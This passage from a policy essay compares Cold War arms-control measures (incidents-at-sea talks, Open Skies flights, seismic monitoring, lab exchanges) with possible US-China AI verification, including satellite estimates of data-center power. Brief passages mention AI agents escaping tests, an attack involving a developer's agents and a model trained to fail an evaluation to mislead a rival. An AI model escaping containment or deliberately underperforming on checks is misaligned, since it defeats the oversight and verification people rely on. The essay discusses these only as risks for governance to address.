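The 1972 agreement gave the two navies somewhere to discuss violations afterwards. In September 2026, Godek and Elmgren proposed a US-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue, which would do something similar for AI. It would be a standing body with four functions:

1. Develop shared definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents.
2. Routinely exchange information about risks, incidents and domestic rules.
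3. Set up procedures for notifying each other of incidents.
4. Consult after an incident and review what happened.

A coordinating group would oversee several subgroups of technical officials, cybersecurity representatives and people from industry, and the two governments would introduce this structure in phases. Existing defense channels, including the MMCA, would deal with military AI in the physical world, so the officials who handle an incident with a drone boat would be different from those who handle an escaped software agent.

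Participants in the dialogue could also write procedures for the AI incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, the channel could carry the first warning, and the participants could later examine why the developer took a week to recognise its own agents. The industry members would matter most at that stage, since officials would probably not understand the records without the developer's help.

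Godek and Elmgren argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain a dialogue if meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides see practical or strategic value in it. The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) has lasted, although Beijing cancelled its meetings after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and they resumed only in 2024. But it has not stopped dangerous encounters, so it may seem an odd model for a dialogue on AI. I think the AI dialogue has a somewhat better chance, because neither government claims a right to run agents in the other's hospital networks. It would have the same trouble as the MMCA if it tried to cover deliberate hacking, which both governments practise and neither will give up.

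The reviews would also have to stay private, because an American company may face lawsuits, and a Chinese official punishment, for admitting what went wrong. The navies could keep their papers private because few outsiders had witnessed the encounters. An attack on a popular platform, however, becomes public within days, and the victims, journalists and legislators will want explanations long before officials meet.

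### Where ships and agents differ

The naval agreement depended on several features of ships that agents lack:

| | Warships | Autonomous military vehicles | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Flag and hull number | Markings, if states agree on them | Often unclear, especially on rented servers |
| Who answers for them | A captain and his navy | The armed forces that deployed them | A company, which may not know what they are doing |
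| Where they meet | Mostly the high seas | Contested waters and airspace | The public internet, or a victim's network |
| Repeated contact | The same fleets for years | Likely in disputed areas | Unpredictable, with frequent new models |

Developers could give each agent a signed digital identifier, much as a ship carries a flag. This would help identify agents that are working normally, but an agent that had escaped from a test might not carry its identifier, and an attacker could remove one or steal somebody else's. Ships can also fly false flags, but a warship is much harder to disguise than an AI agent.

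Governments also have less authority over agents than over warships. The Soviet admiral who promised to punish his pilot had the power to do it. An American official can ask a developer to change its tests, but may need a court order or a new law to force the change. Beijing has firmer control over its companies, so it can keep its promises more easily, but it would also find it harder to claim that a company acted alone. The cargo ships that obstructed the Impeccable show why such claims meet with suspicion. An agreement could make each government responsible for agents run from its territory, just as states have duties regarding ships that fly their flag. A government could then no longer excuse itself by saying that an agent was private, though it would still have to find out who ran it.

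Repeated contact gave the navies a reason to behave well. A Soviet captain who harassed an American ship one month could expect similar treatment the next, and many of the same officers would discuss the incident at the annual review. An AI developer, however, may have replaced the model behind an incident before a yearly meeting. Quarterly reviews would help, and reviewers could concentrate on the developer's testing practices, which probably change more slowly than its models.

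Agents can also cause trouble in countries outside the agreement. A US-China dialogue would not have included Australia after the Medicare incident, even if the agent had come from one of those two countries. Other governments had to negotiate their own incidents-at-sea agreements with Moscow. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members, including the United States, that signed one. Britain signed in 1986, fourteen years after the Americans, and Turkey signed in 2004. Australia could ask Washington and Beijing for similar agreements on AI agents, but it would be negotiating as a country whose networks their agents might enter. It has few frontier agents of its own, so it could offer little restraint in return.

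## Open Skies and the observation of data centers from above

The naval rules governed encounters in waters that no state owned. A state that accepts overflights gives up more, because it lets a rival's aircraft photograph its bases and factories. The United States proposed such flights to the Soviet Union in 1955, and the Open Skies Treaty allowed them from 2002, but the United States and Russia have both since left the treaty. Anyone can now buy similar pictures of data centers taken by satellite.

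### Eisenhower's offer and the 1992 treaty

At the Geneva summit in July 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other complete blueprints of their military establishments and let each other's aircraft photograph them. The flights could have shown that neither side was preparing a surprise attack. They would also have given Washington much new intelligence, since nobody had observation satellites yet. The Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty*, a 2000 report to Congress, recounts that Soviet leaders rejected the offer because they thought it would legalise espionage. Their objection had some merit, because Soviet officials could already learn a lot about American bases from newspapers and road maps and so had less to gain from the exchange.

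The United States began flying U-2 spy planes over the Soviet Union without permission in 1956. After 1960 both countries came to rely on satellites. Satellites are the best-known example of national technical means, a state's own satellites and sensors for watching another state without its help.

President George H. W. Bush revived Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal in May 1989. American satellites could by then observe most of what an aircraft would, and Bush mainly wanted to test whether Soviet leaders meant what they said about openness. When talks opened in February 1990, Soviet negotiators tried to close large areas to the flights and to allow only ordinary cameras. NATO wanted cameras that could resolve details of 7.5 centimetres, as well as spectrometers and air samplers, which might have revealed what a factory was making, such as chemical weapons.

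After the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, the Soviet Union agreed to open all its territory to observation flights, provided it could require the use of its own aircraft. NATO gave up the air samplers and accepted the Soviet limit of 30 centimetres on camera resolution. Members of both former blocs signed the treaty in March 1992, but Russia and Belarus took so long to ratify it that it did not take effect until January 2002.

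### How an agreed flight worked

Each state had to accept a set number of flights a year and could not make more than that number itself. The quota was 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, and much lower for small countries. No state could use more than half of another's quota. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Spain, for example, had to accept four flights, so no single country could make more than two.

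The Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002) gives the full text, which sets out the procedure in great detail:

1. The visiting team announced its arrival at least 72 hours ahead.
2. On arrival it handed over a planned route. It could take off 24 hours later.
3. The host could propose changes for safety, but could not put any part of its territory off limits.
4. The aircraft could not circle over a place or cross its own path, which stopped the crew from studying one site at length.
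5. The team had to finish within 96 hours of arriving.

The host had three days to pause any exercise it did not want photographed. But it learned the route only a day before the flight, too late to hide a large body of troops.

The treaty limited the sensors' resolution, so cameras could distinguish two objects only if they were at least 30 centimetres apart. The limit was 50 centimetres for infrared scanners, which record heat, and three metres for radar. American officials said this was enough to tell a tank from a truck, but usually not one model of tank from another. Every sensor had to be of a type that all members could buy.

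Any member could send experts to help certify an aircraft and its sensors. The host could inspect the aircraft again before the flight and put its own officers on board, including one at each sensor station. On the way in and out of the country, the sensors were blocked by covers that the crew could not open from inside. If the host still did not trust the visitors' aircraft, it could provide one of its own. All members could request copies of all the images, according to The Moscow Times (2020).

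### What the flights added, and why Washington and Moscow left

The United States and Russia learned little from the flights that their satellites had not already shown them. Most other members had no such satellites, so the treaty gave them their first chance to collect hard evidence about a neighbour's forces themselves. The United States still benefited, because its officials could show Open Skies photographs to anyone, while they rarely published satellite photographs for fear of revealing how good the satellites were. The observed country would also have trouble calling an Open Skies photograph a fake, since its own officers had been on the aircraft.

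Members of the Open Skies Treaty had made more than 1,500 flights by 2020, but they quarrelled about access. In 2014 Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres, saying that a long Polish flight had disrupted air traffic. The United States responded by restricting Russian flights over Hawaii.

A second dispute arose from the treaty's rule that aircraft must stay ten kilometres from the border of any non-member state. Russia had recognised the breakaway Georgian regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent states, so it closed a ten-kilometre strip along their borders. Almost every other member regarded the regions as part of Georgia, which was also a member. As in the Black Sea in 1988, better procedures could not settle a disagreement about who had rights where.

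President Trump announced in May 2020 that the United States would leave the Open Skies Treaty, citing Russian violations, and it left that November. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo also claimed that Russia appeared to be using the images to choose civilian infrastructure it could hit with precision missiles. Russia then asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not pass their images to the United States. It did not get the guarantees it wanted and left in December 2021, ten weeks before it invaded Ukraine. By then commercial satellite companies were publishing pictures of the Russian military camps and doing much of what the treaty had once done for small states.

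### How analysts estimate a data center's capacity

A data center turns nearly all its electricity into heat, which it usually removes with large machines outside the building or on its roof. An analyst who can count and measure those machines can estimate how much power the computers use. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the organisation does this for its public database of AI data centers.

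Its analysts find most sites through news, company announcements and earlier research, then look for them in satellite pictures. They check for three things that warehouses and factories seldom have together: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation. They identify the type of cooling, count the units and measure the fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, gives the capacity of each unit. The next step is simple arithmetic:

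IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that reaches the computers. The overhead accounts for heat from lights and power supplies. To get the power of the whole facility, Epoch multiplies IT power by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others. It then infers the likely chips from the owner and the opening date, and estimates their number by dividing the IT power by the power needed for each chip and its share of the server.

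At one Google building in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. The estimate was much less accurate for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, where the analysts mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

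Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate. Where Epoch could compare its estimates with another figure, they fell between 77% and 118% of that figure, but Epoch had used some of the same data to adjust its model. More cautiously, Epoch says that a given estimate of IT power will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

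Permits improve the estimates considerably. American data centers usually need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may list every generator and include blueprints. Observers of Chinese sites often have less information. Epoch used regulatory filings for its *Google Omaha* estimate, but lists none among its sources for *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, a large site in Inner Mongolia. The United States is easier to study without permission than China, just as it was easier to study than the Soviet Union in 1955.

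In late November 2026, Epoch AI's public list covered 96 sites with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts. Earlier that month, Epoch estimated that the list covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 78%. So even the best public list may leave out most of that capacity. The table gives Epoch's estimates for three of the largest sites and two Chinese ones. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

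| Site | IT power, megawatts | H100-equivalents | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1.27 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (SpaceXAI) | 946 | 1,112,000 | 0.85 |
| Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 | 1,019,000 | 0.81 |
| Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia (VNET) | 221 | 123,000 | 1.80 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia (Huawei) | 170 | 81,000 | 2.10 |

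Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger at 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. That figure might reassure an American official who feared a huge Chinese program, but only if he believed Horinger was among China's largest sites. These estimates also go out of date quickly, because the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024.

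### The Federation of American Scientists' study

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tested what ordinary satellite photographs can show at two sites. Its author had worked on Epoch's database, so the study is not a fully independent check of Epoch's methods.

The first site was a data center that Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On April 21, 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. A picture taken on April 3 showed that builders had not finished the foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna had originally said the site would be running by the third quarter of 2025, then moved the first phase to December 2026. Anyone relying on the company's announcements would have thought the project was much further along than it was, and a rival government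 could make the same mistake about a state project.

The second site was the first Colossus data center in Memphis, built by Elon Musk's xAI. The author identified three substations there. The local utility had published a capacity of about 150 megawatts for one of them, and the author inferred that another of similar size could supply about the same. The utility's later announcement broadly confirmed this. Epoch's method, based on the cooling equipment, gave a total of between 200 and 500 megawatts for the site, compared with a published figure of 300.

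In spring 2025, photographs from a specially commissioned flight showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Memphis data center, where the company had sought permits for 15. xAI began removing the extra turbines after residents complained, and a satellite photograph from October showed 12. Outsiders had caught the discrepancy and later confirmed its correction without going inside. They could not have counted the chips this way, because chips are kept indoors. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite photographs much better for following construction than for monitoring a finished site, and poorly suited to finding an unknown one.

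### One site, several answers

The Memphis site had about 200,000 chips and a planned grid supply of 300 megawatts, or about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling. The real figure may be somewhat higher, since the site's gas turbines could add to the grid supply.

Suppose an analyst finds a similar site elsewhere and estimates from its substations and cooling that it can draw 450 megawatts. That would power 300,000 chips at 1.5 kilowatts each. If the power estimate is off by up to a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the number could be from about 214,000 to 420,000.

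Suppose the owner installed Nvidia's newer B200 chips instead. In the version Nvidia sells in large racks, each chip can draw about 1.2 kilowatts. Epoch multiplies this by 1.74 to cover the rest of the server and other computing equipment, which gives 2.1 kilowatts. Cooling and other building systems add about another 30%, bringing the total to 2.7 kilowatts. The same 450 megawatts would then power only about 166,000 chips, just over half as many. But each does the work of roughly 2.5 H100s, so the site would have the computing power of about 420,000 H100s, 40% more than before.

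With Huawei's chips the result goes the other way. About 346 of the 450 megawatts would reach the computers, which at Horinger's ratio of power to computing capacity corresponds to about 165,000 H100-equivalents. An analyst who does not know which chips are inside, and whose power estimate may be off by a factor of 1.4, would have to allow for a range of about 118,000 to 590,000. In practice the owner's nationality and the opening date narrow the range, unless somebody has smuggled in better chips, which is what American officials would most want to detect.

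Analysts can't tell from these numbers what the site is for. With 300,000 H100s, a developer could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about ten days, or it could use the same chips to answer customers' questions all year. Both uses heat the building. Analysts can sometimes tell that a site is operating. For its *Huawei Horinger* estimate, Epoch AI looked for water vapour above the cooling towers and coloured streaks on the fans. The streaks appear when the blades are turning, because a satellite records different colours at slightly different moments.

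Measuring a data center's heat over time might help show whether it is training a model or serving customers, since customers usually send fewer requests at night, while a large training run uses fairly steady power for weeks. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can take thermal pictures with a resolution of 3.5 metres, but occasional pictures are a poor substitute for a continuous record. An operator could also fill the quiet hours with other jobs, as many would do anyway to avoid leaving expensive chips idle.

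### What pictures leave out

Satellite pictures of a data center do not show who is using it. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user, but a satellite would have shown the same roofs and fans whichever company was using the chips. Epoch can list ByteDance only as a possible owner and user of the chips at the VNET site in Ulanqab. The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects* reports that the area around Horinger holds 62 computing centres, and a military tenant in one of them would look like any other customer.

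Small sites are harder to find. Epoch warns that data centers below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing capacity. A state that wanted 450 megawatts unnoticed could build ten sites of 45 megawatts, or put the chips in existing buildings in a city. Computation would be slower because chips in different places exchange data more slowly, but this penalty may shrink. China is working to link scattered data centers into one network using Huawei's technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is converting farmland into data centers*. The project has an obvious commercial purpose, but it would also make dispersal more practical.

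Some large buildings are also hard to assess from above. Amazon's standard building can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious fans outside. A site inside a mountain would hide its halls, but it would still need power lines and some way to release hundreds of megawatts of heat. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* makes a similar point about the chillers at big sites. I therefore think a single hidden site on the scale of Colossus 2 is unlikely, and a program spread over many ordinary sites is the more serious possibility.

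Satellite images also cannot reveal secret improvements in training methods. Such improvements could make an estimate of a data center's capacity as misleading as a truthful notice of a training run's size.

Pictures are more useful for checking alarming claims about size. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* repeats a Bloomberg report, based on one unnamed source, that the Chinese developer Z.ai had finished a one-gigawatt site and switched on part of it. At full power, it would rival the largest sites on Epoch's list. American officials could check the claim themselves, because the cooling equipment for a site that large would be easy to count once they knew where to look.

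### Shared pictures, agreed flights and site lists

Washington and Beijing could exchange satellite pictures of each other's data centers, or ask a neutral body to collect them. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that international organizations use imagery as one check on future AI agreements, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency already has a team that analyzes it for nuclear safeguards. Shared pictures would help states that cannot afford much analysis of their own. The two rivals would learn almost nothing new, because both already have excellent satellites. Commercial pictures, with a resolution of 25 centimeters, are also sharper than the Open Skies limit. The rivals might still benefit from one set of pictures that both accept as genuine, particularly now that AI can produce convincing fakes.

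Agreed flights would add a little to what satellites can show. An airborne infrared scanner at the Open Skies limit of 50 centimetres would pick up details seven times finer than the HotSat-2 satellite can, probably enough to tell which cooling units were running. Analysts could then estimate a site's actual power use as well as its capacity. But each flight would cover only one hour, and with 72 hours' notice an operator could pause a training run or start up idle machines.

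Flights are also expensive. The Congressional Research Service cited estimates of $165,000 or more for each American flight, while a good recent satellite picture costs hundreds to several thousand dollars. China and the United States also seem unlikely to agree to flights. China already objects to American surveillance off its coast, and the United States shot down the Chinese balloon in 2023. If they did agree, they might start with the old Soviet condition that the host provides the aircraft. A local company's drone, carrying a thermal camera that both sides had tested, could fly over one data center while visiting officials watched the screen.

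A list of sites would address the questions that pictures leave open. Each government could declare its data centers above, say, 100 megawatts every year, giving each one's location, power supply, owner, main users and any military funding. Eisenhower's blueprints would have served a similar purpose. India and Pakistan already exchange similar lists for their nuclear installations. They agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's installations, and they have exchanged lists of the locations every January since 1992, even in 2002, when their armies were massed at the border. Each country reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first list.

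Satellites could check the declared locations of data centers and roughly check their declared power. If they found a large undeclared site, the rival could ask about it, and an unconvincing answer would be informative. The names of a data center's users would be more valuable but much harder to confirm, probably requiring contracts, records or a visit.

Washington would gain more than Beijing. American sites are already the best documented in the world, so Beijing would learn mainly about secret rental deals and any military tenants, while Washington would get a map of Chinese computing that it now has to piece together. As with notices of training runs, Chinese officials would worry about export controls, though they might agree to a list that left out chip types.

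A list of data centers could also serve as a list of targets. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* calls this the transparency-security trade-off, in which access sufficient to prove compliance may also expose secrets or targets. The board thinks it is most acute where basic facts such as location or computing capacity could leak other strategic information. For large sites, I doubt that disclosing locations adds much danger, since a state able to strike a data center can find one that uses as much power as a city. Details are riskier because the substations and cooling equipment that let analysts estimate capacity are also what an attacker would hit to shut the site down, so a declaration should give totals and omit site plans. For small or hidden sites, the location itself is the secret, and a government that feared sabotage would be most tempted to omit the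 sites its rival most wanted to know about.

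## Contacts between laboratories

A laboratory's scientists know what it is working on, which satellite pictures do not show. From the late 1970s, American scientists met Chinese, Soviet and later Russian colleagues, sometimes inside the institutes that designed nuclear weapons, and could ask them about their work. These meetings also exposed the American scientists to accusations of spying, and such accusations ended the exchanges between American and Chinese weapons laboratories in 1999.

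### Seismic stations in Kazakhstan

In the mid-1980s the Reagan administration argued that nobody could reliably verify a ban on nuclear tests, and accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the two countries' agreed 150-kiloton limit on underground explosions. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, set out to show that verification was possible. On May 28, 1986, its chairman, Adrian DeWind, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place three seismic stations around each country's main test site. In July the Los Angeles Times reported that American scientists had installed about a dozen instruments in the hills of Kazakhstan, the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet test site.

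NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put the first year's cost at $2.4 million. The group planned to lower better instruments into boreholes 300 feet deep to detect explosions as small as a few tons. American officials were less welcoming than their Soviet counterparts. They would let Soviet seismologists see the proposed Nevada sites only if the seismologists also watched a nuclear explosion in Nevada and a demonstration of the American method for measuring large tests. The Soviet side had not accepted by November, so NRDC prepared to build the Nevada stations without showing the sites to its Soviet partners.

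The stations were relevant to the charge of cheating because they showed how well the local rock carries seismic waves. According to an abstract in Grantome, a database of research grants, the nearest earlier data came from Iran, Afghanistan and India, after the waves had crossed geologically active regions. The rock under Kazakhstan weakens waves less than the rock under Nevada, so an equal explosion there looks bigger from far away. Suppose the difference is 0.35 on the magnitude scale, and magnitude rises by 0.75 for every tenfold increase in explosive power. An analyst using the Nevada formula would then overestimate the power of a Soviet test by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9, and mistake a legal 150-kiloton explosion for one of about 440 kilotons. The US government did apply a correction, but experts disagreed about whether it was large enough.

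In *Советско-американский проект*, a Russian history of the project, Amramina and Pilipenko write that the finding that the allegations of violations were mistaken helped get stalled negotiations moving. This probably overstates its effect somewhat, since Mikhail Gorbachev wanted a test ban anyway, and Soviet officials reportedly made the Americans switch the stations off during Soviet tests. The project did change minds in Congress. According to NRDC, it led the House of Representatives to vote in August 1986 to stop funding all but the smallest tests for a year, although Congress dropped the measure before the Iceland summit that October.

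### Exchanges with Russia

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the American government feared that nuclear material or unpaid weapons scientists would end up in other countries. Siegfried Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, first visited Russia's two main weapons institutes in 1992. Scientists from the three American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, then began working directly with the institutes. They helped the Russians guard and count their nuclear material, and the two sides did basic physics together. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that the scientists worked as peers, and that cooperation in basic science could lead to work on more sensitive subjects.

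A separate agreement in December 1994 covered warhead safety and security. With American support, Russian scientists built a system that automatically tracked the location and condition of weapons. Participants later recalled that the Americans could guide their Russian colleagues by telling them which designs would not work, without describing American designs.

The scientists also worked on how to prove that a container held weapons material without revealing the weapon's design. Radiation measurements could prove this, but they also reveal the material's age, mass and composition. In 2000 the laboratories demonstrated an "information barrier" at Los Alamos. A detector inside a shielded system took the full measurement, and the system showed visitors only whether the result met an agreed limit, such as a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1. The warhead agreement lapsed in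 2005 amid diplomatic problems and rising costs, and the two governments never used the barrier to check a treaty.

### Inside China's weapons institutes

The Chinese contacts began more casually. In 1978 a delegation of Chinese scientists toured the unclassified parts of Los Alamos. One of them, the physicist Yang Fujia of Fudan University, had little-known ties to the weapons program, and he spent the next 16 years arranging visits. In the early 1980s he got Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, into the Lop Nur nuclear test site. Agnew took home rock samples so that his old laboratory could learn how the ground there carries seismic waves. Five more Americans visited Lop Nur in 1990. Three had links to intelligence analysis, and Hecker writes that their hosts knew it.

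In October 1994 Hecker and four colleagues visited the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), the organisation that designs China's nuclear weapons, at Mianyang in Sichuan. They learned more about CAEP than any American had before. Their hosts discussed how they would maintain their weapons once testing stopped, and were willing to talk about the Tiananmen Square protests. China tested a nuclear device at Lop Nur that week. Hecker did not know about the test at the time, although his host ran the organisation responsible for it.

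The State Department approved a formal exchange program between American and Chinese laboratories. Prindle, who managed the China work at Sandia, describes it in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998). Scientists met without officials in the room, but an American group from six government bodies checked that each activity fitted US policy, and the topics were mostly limited to arms control and nonproliferation. The United States sent China no money, though it did send money to Russia.

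The program held its first workshops in 1996. Its largest project was a model storage room for nuclear material near Beijing. The Chinese provided the building, the material and the measuring instruments, and the Americans provided sensors, an alarm display and accounting software. Scientists showed the system to Chinese officials and nuclear managers for a week in the summer of 1998. At a 1997 workshop, American scientists had explained how they advise their government on which nuclear exports to control. Eighteen Chinese weapons scientists travelled 28 hours to attend, and the US embassy called the meeting its "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear establishment.

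Chinese scientists refused a seemingly harmless American proposal to record mine blasts in both countries, which was meant to help monitors of a test ban tell mining blasts from nuclear tests. The institute that had run China's tests was worried that outsiders might use the data to work out the power of its past explosions. A calculation like the one for Kazakhstan shows why this was a concern.

### The Cox report

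In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, to find out whether two American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles. The committee soon widened its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese man had approached the CIA in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W88, a warhead for American submarine missiles. The committee concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. All nine members, five Republicans and four Democrats, approved the report and released a declassified version on May 25, 1999, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Cox Report*. They also told government agencies to examine the risks of scientific exchanges between China and the laboratories.

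China probably did spy, though it denied the charge. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, which assessed the damage for the intelligence agencies, agreed that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage, but thought China had more likely used it to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It is unclear how much the information helped. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions* (1999) quotes John Spratt, a Democrat on the committee, who called it "a reach" to claim that stolen secrets had put Chinese warhead designs on a par with American ones.

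There is much less evidence that the secrets leaked through the exchange program. The W88 information reached the CIA a year before the program's first workshops, so the workshops cannot have been the source, though some earlier visit could have been. Marco Di Capua of Livermore insisted in *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* that elaborate controls had applied from the start. He was defending work that his own laboratory took part in, but Prindle had described the same controls before the scandal. Di Capua's paper appeared in a critique by Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, put together by Stanford scholars, that found several of the committee's conclusions unwarranted.

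In March 1999 Los Alamos fired Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist, and prosecutors later persuaded a judge to hold him in solitary confinement. The government never charged him with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, considers the security violations serious but says that nobody has since proved the accusations of Chinese espionage there. American agencies and Congress discouraged further contact between American and Chinese laboratories, and Beijing broke off relations with the American laboratories.

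The Jeremiah panel had wanted the government to weigh the benefits of the contacts before giving them up. Efforts to revive them failed over the wording of a statement about past cooperation. From 2004, General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw China's weapons research, wanted the US Energy Department to state in writing that the cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". American officials would say it had been legal but could not agree that it had been beneficial. Qian had personal reasons to insist, because many Chinese people had believed the Cox report and concluded that their celebrated bomb designers were copyists. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reported a new call to resume the visits, starting with less sensitive work, but the weapons laboratories never resumed them.

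American laboratories kept helping China's civilian institutes, for example by securing radioactive sources near the venues of the 2008 Olympics. But the Americans could no longer see what China's weapons institutes were doing. Those institutes continued to work with their Russian counterparts until at least 2020, mostly on science relevant to weapons.

Critics of the exchanges can also draw on Hecker's history. He thinks Chinese visitors were less interested in warhead designs than in how American laboratories recruited people and organised research, and that CAEP later rebuilt itself along American lines. Although much of this knowledge also reached China through students and published papers, a visit can still help a rival build better weapons even if it reveals no secrets.

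### What AI laboratories could share

OpenAI and Berkeley's 2023 workshop drew people from AI companies, universities and think tanks. In its proceedings, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) list hotlines, incident sharing, published descriptions of models and their limits, marks that identify AI-made content, joint exercises, and shared data and tests. None of the named authors gave a Chinese affiliation, so the list is best read as an early statement of what American and British experts thought possible. Four of the ideas would suit contacts between laboratories:

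| What they share | What the other side gains | What could still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | A chance to look for the same fault in its own systems | That the developer has an agent able to do such things |
| Evaluation procedures | Results that both sides can compare | Tasks that a rival can train its models on |
| Safety tests and examples of requests a model should refuse | Better safeguards, especially for small companies | A list of dangerous questions |
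| Joint exercises | Knowledge of who does what in an emergency | Weak points in the response |

A short incident report from a developer whose agent had escaped from a test might describe the agent's permissions, how it got out, what staff noticed first and how they stopped it. Engineers elsewhere could then check their own test environments without learning how the developer had trained the agent. The workshop's participants could not settle which events should count as incidents, or how to ensure accurate reports while protecting intellectual property and users' privacy. They noted that other industries remove names from such reports and send them through a trusted third party.

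Sharing evaluation procedures would show each side how the other reaches its conclusions. Suppose two laboratories test whether a model can break into a computer network. One gives its model ten minutes and no tools, while the other gives its model a week and a full set of hacking software. The first may truthfully report that its model is harmless, and the second that an equally capable model is dangerous. If they agreed on the time, tools and scoring, each could run the test itself and decide how much to publish. The workshop also suggested that people from several organisations attack a model together to find its weaknesses, and rehearse a crisis in a tabletop exercise.

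Shoker and colleagues believed such sharing was possible because safety and performance are separate lines of research. They count a model's knowledge of nuclear physics as a capability and its refusal to describe how to build a bomb as a safeguard. Companies often publish safety research for this reason. But Miles Brundage, one of Shoker's co-authors, was more cautious two years later. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) support cooperation with China but concede that safety and capabilities are "deeply intertwined".

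The history of the field supports the later view. Safety researchers helped develop the technique of training models on human ratings of their answers, partly to make models do what people want. The technique also made chatbots far more useful, so companies now use it to build products. A method that keeps an agent on task for days would be a safety advance too, and every developer would want it for commercial reasons.

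Sharing evaluations creates a different difficulty, because a model's score on a hacking test would reveal its abilities to a rival, and a good set of difficult tasks is valuable training material. China's test institute turned down the mining study over a similar fear. Laboratories could share old tests, or tests for weaker models that are already public. They could also copy the information barrier and report only whether a model had passed an agreed limit, so that scores of 55 and 95 would both be reported as "above 50". The nuclear detector measured an object in front of it, but an AI developer could submit a weaker copy of its model, or one trained to fail, and the rival could not tell from the result.

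I think laboratories can fairly safely share knowledge of how to respond to failures, including fixes for software flaws, procedures for shutting down an agent and ways to isolate a test. Results from the newest models are much harder to separate from capabilities, and a nervous government would want those results most.

### Scientists' meetings and company commitments

Before Hecker's 1994 trip, Yang Fujia told him that he could deal directly with CAEP if he came as a scientist, but would have to go through the military authorities if he came as an official. "No mixing," Yang added. AI meetings need a similar distinction, because signing a joint statement does not commit a researcher's employer or government.

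The International Dialogues on AI Safety are meetings of scientists that Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and other prominent researchers began in Britain in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In Shanghai in July 2025, they called on governments to require developers to show that advanced systems are safe. The statements show that senior Chinese and Western scientists share some fears about AI, but companies do not have to follow them.

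The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held a Track II dialogue since October 2019. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, count 14 rounds by June 2026, along with three reports on terminology. Agreed definitions matter because the two governments could not agree on a name for the incidents their new channel will cover. American and Chinese nuclear scientists compiled a glossary in the 1990s for much the same reason. In June 2026 Xiao was still recommending joint discussions of safety testing as a next step.

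Company employees attend some of these talks. Staff from OpenAI and Anthropic met Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023, and Anthropic's staff were at the Singapore meeting where a Chinese representative asked for access to Mythos. Fu Hongyu of Alibaba's research institute joined *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), a podcast episode from Tsinghua's CISS that discussed what industry experience could add to Track II talks. A company that lets its staff attend has agreed to let them talk, but not necessarily to release any data.

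In May 2024 the Chinese developer Zhipu AI joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others in pledging to publish how they would handle severe risks. That December, 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments of their own. A company can keep these promises without speaking to a foreign competitor.

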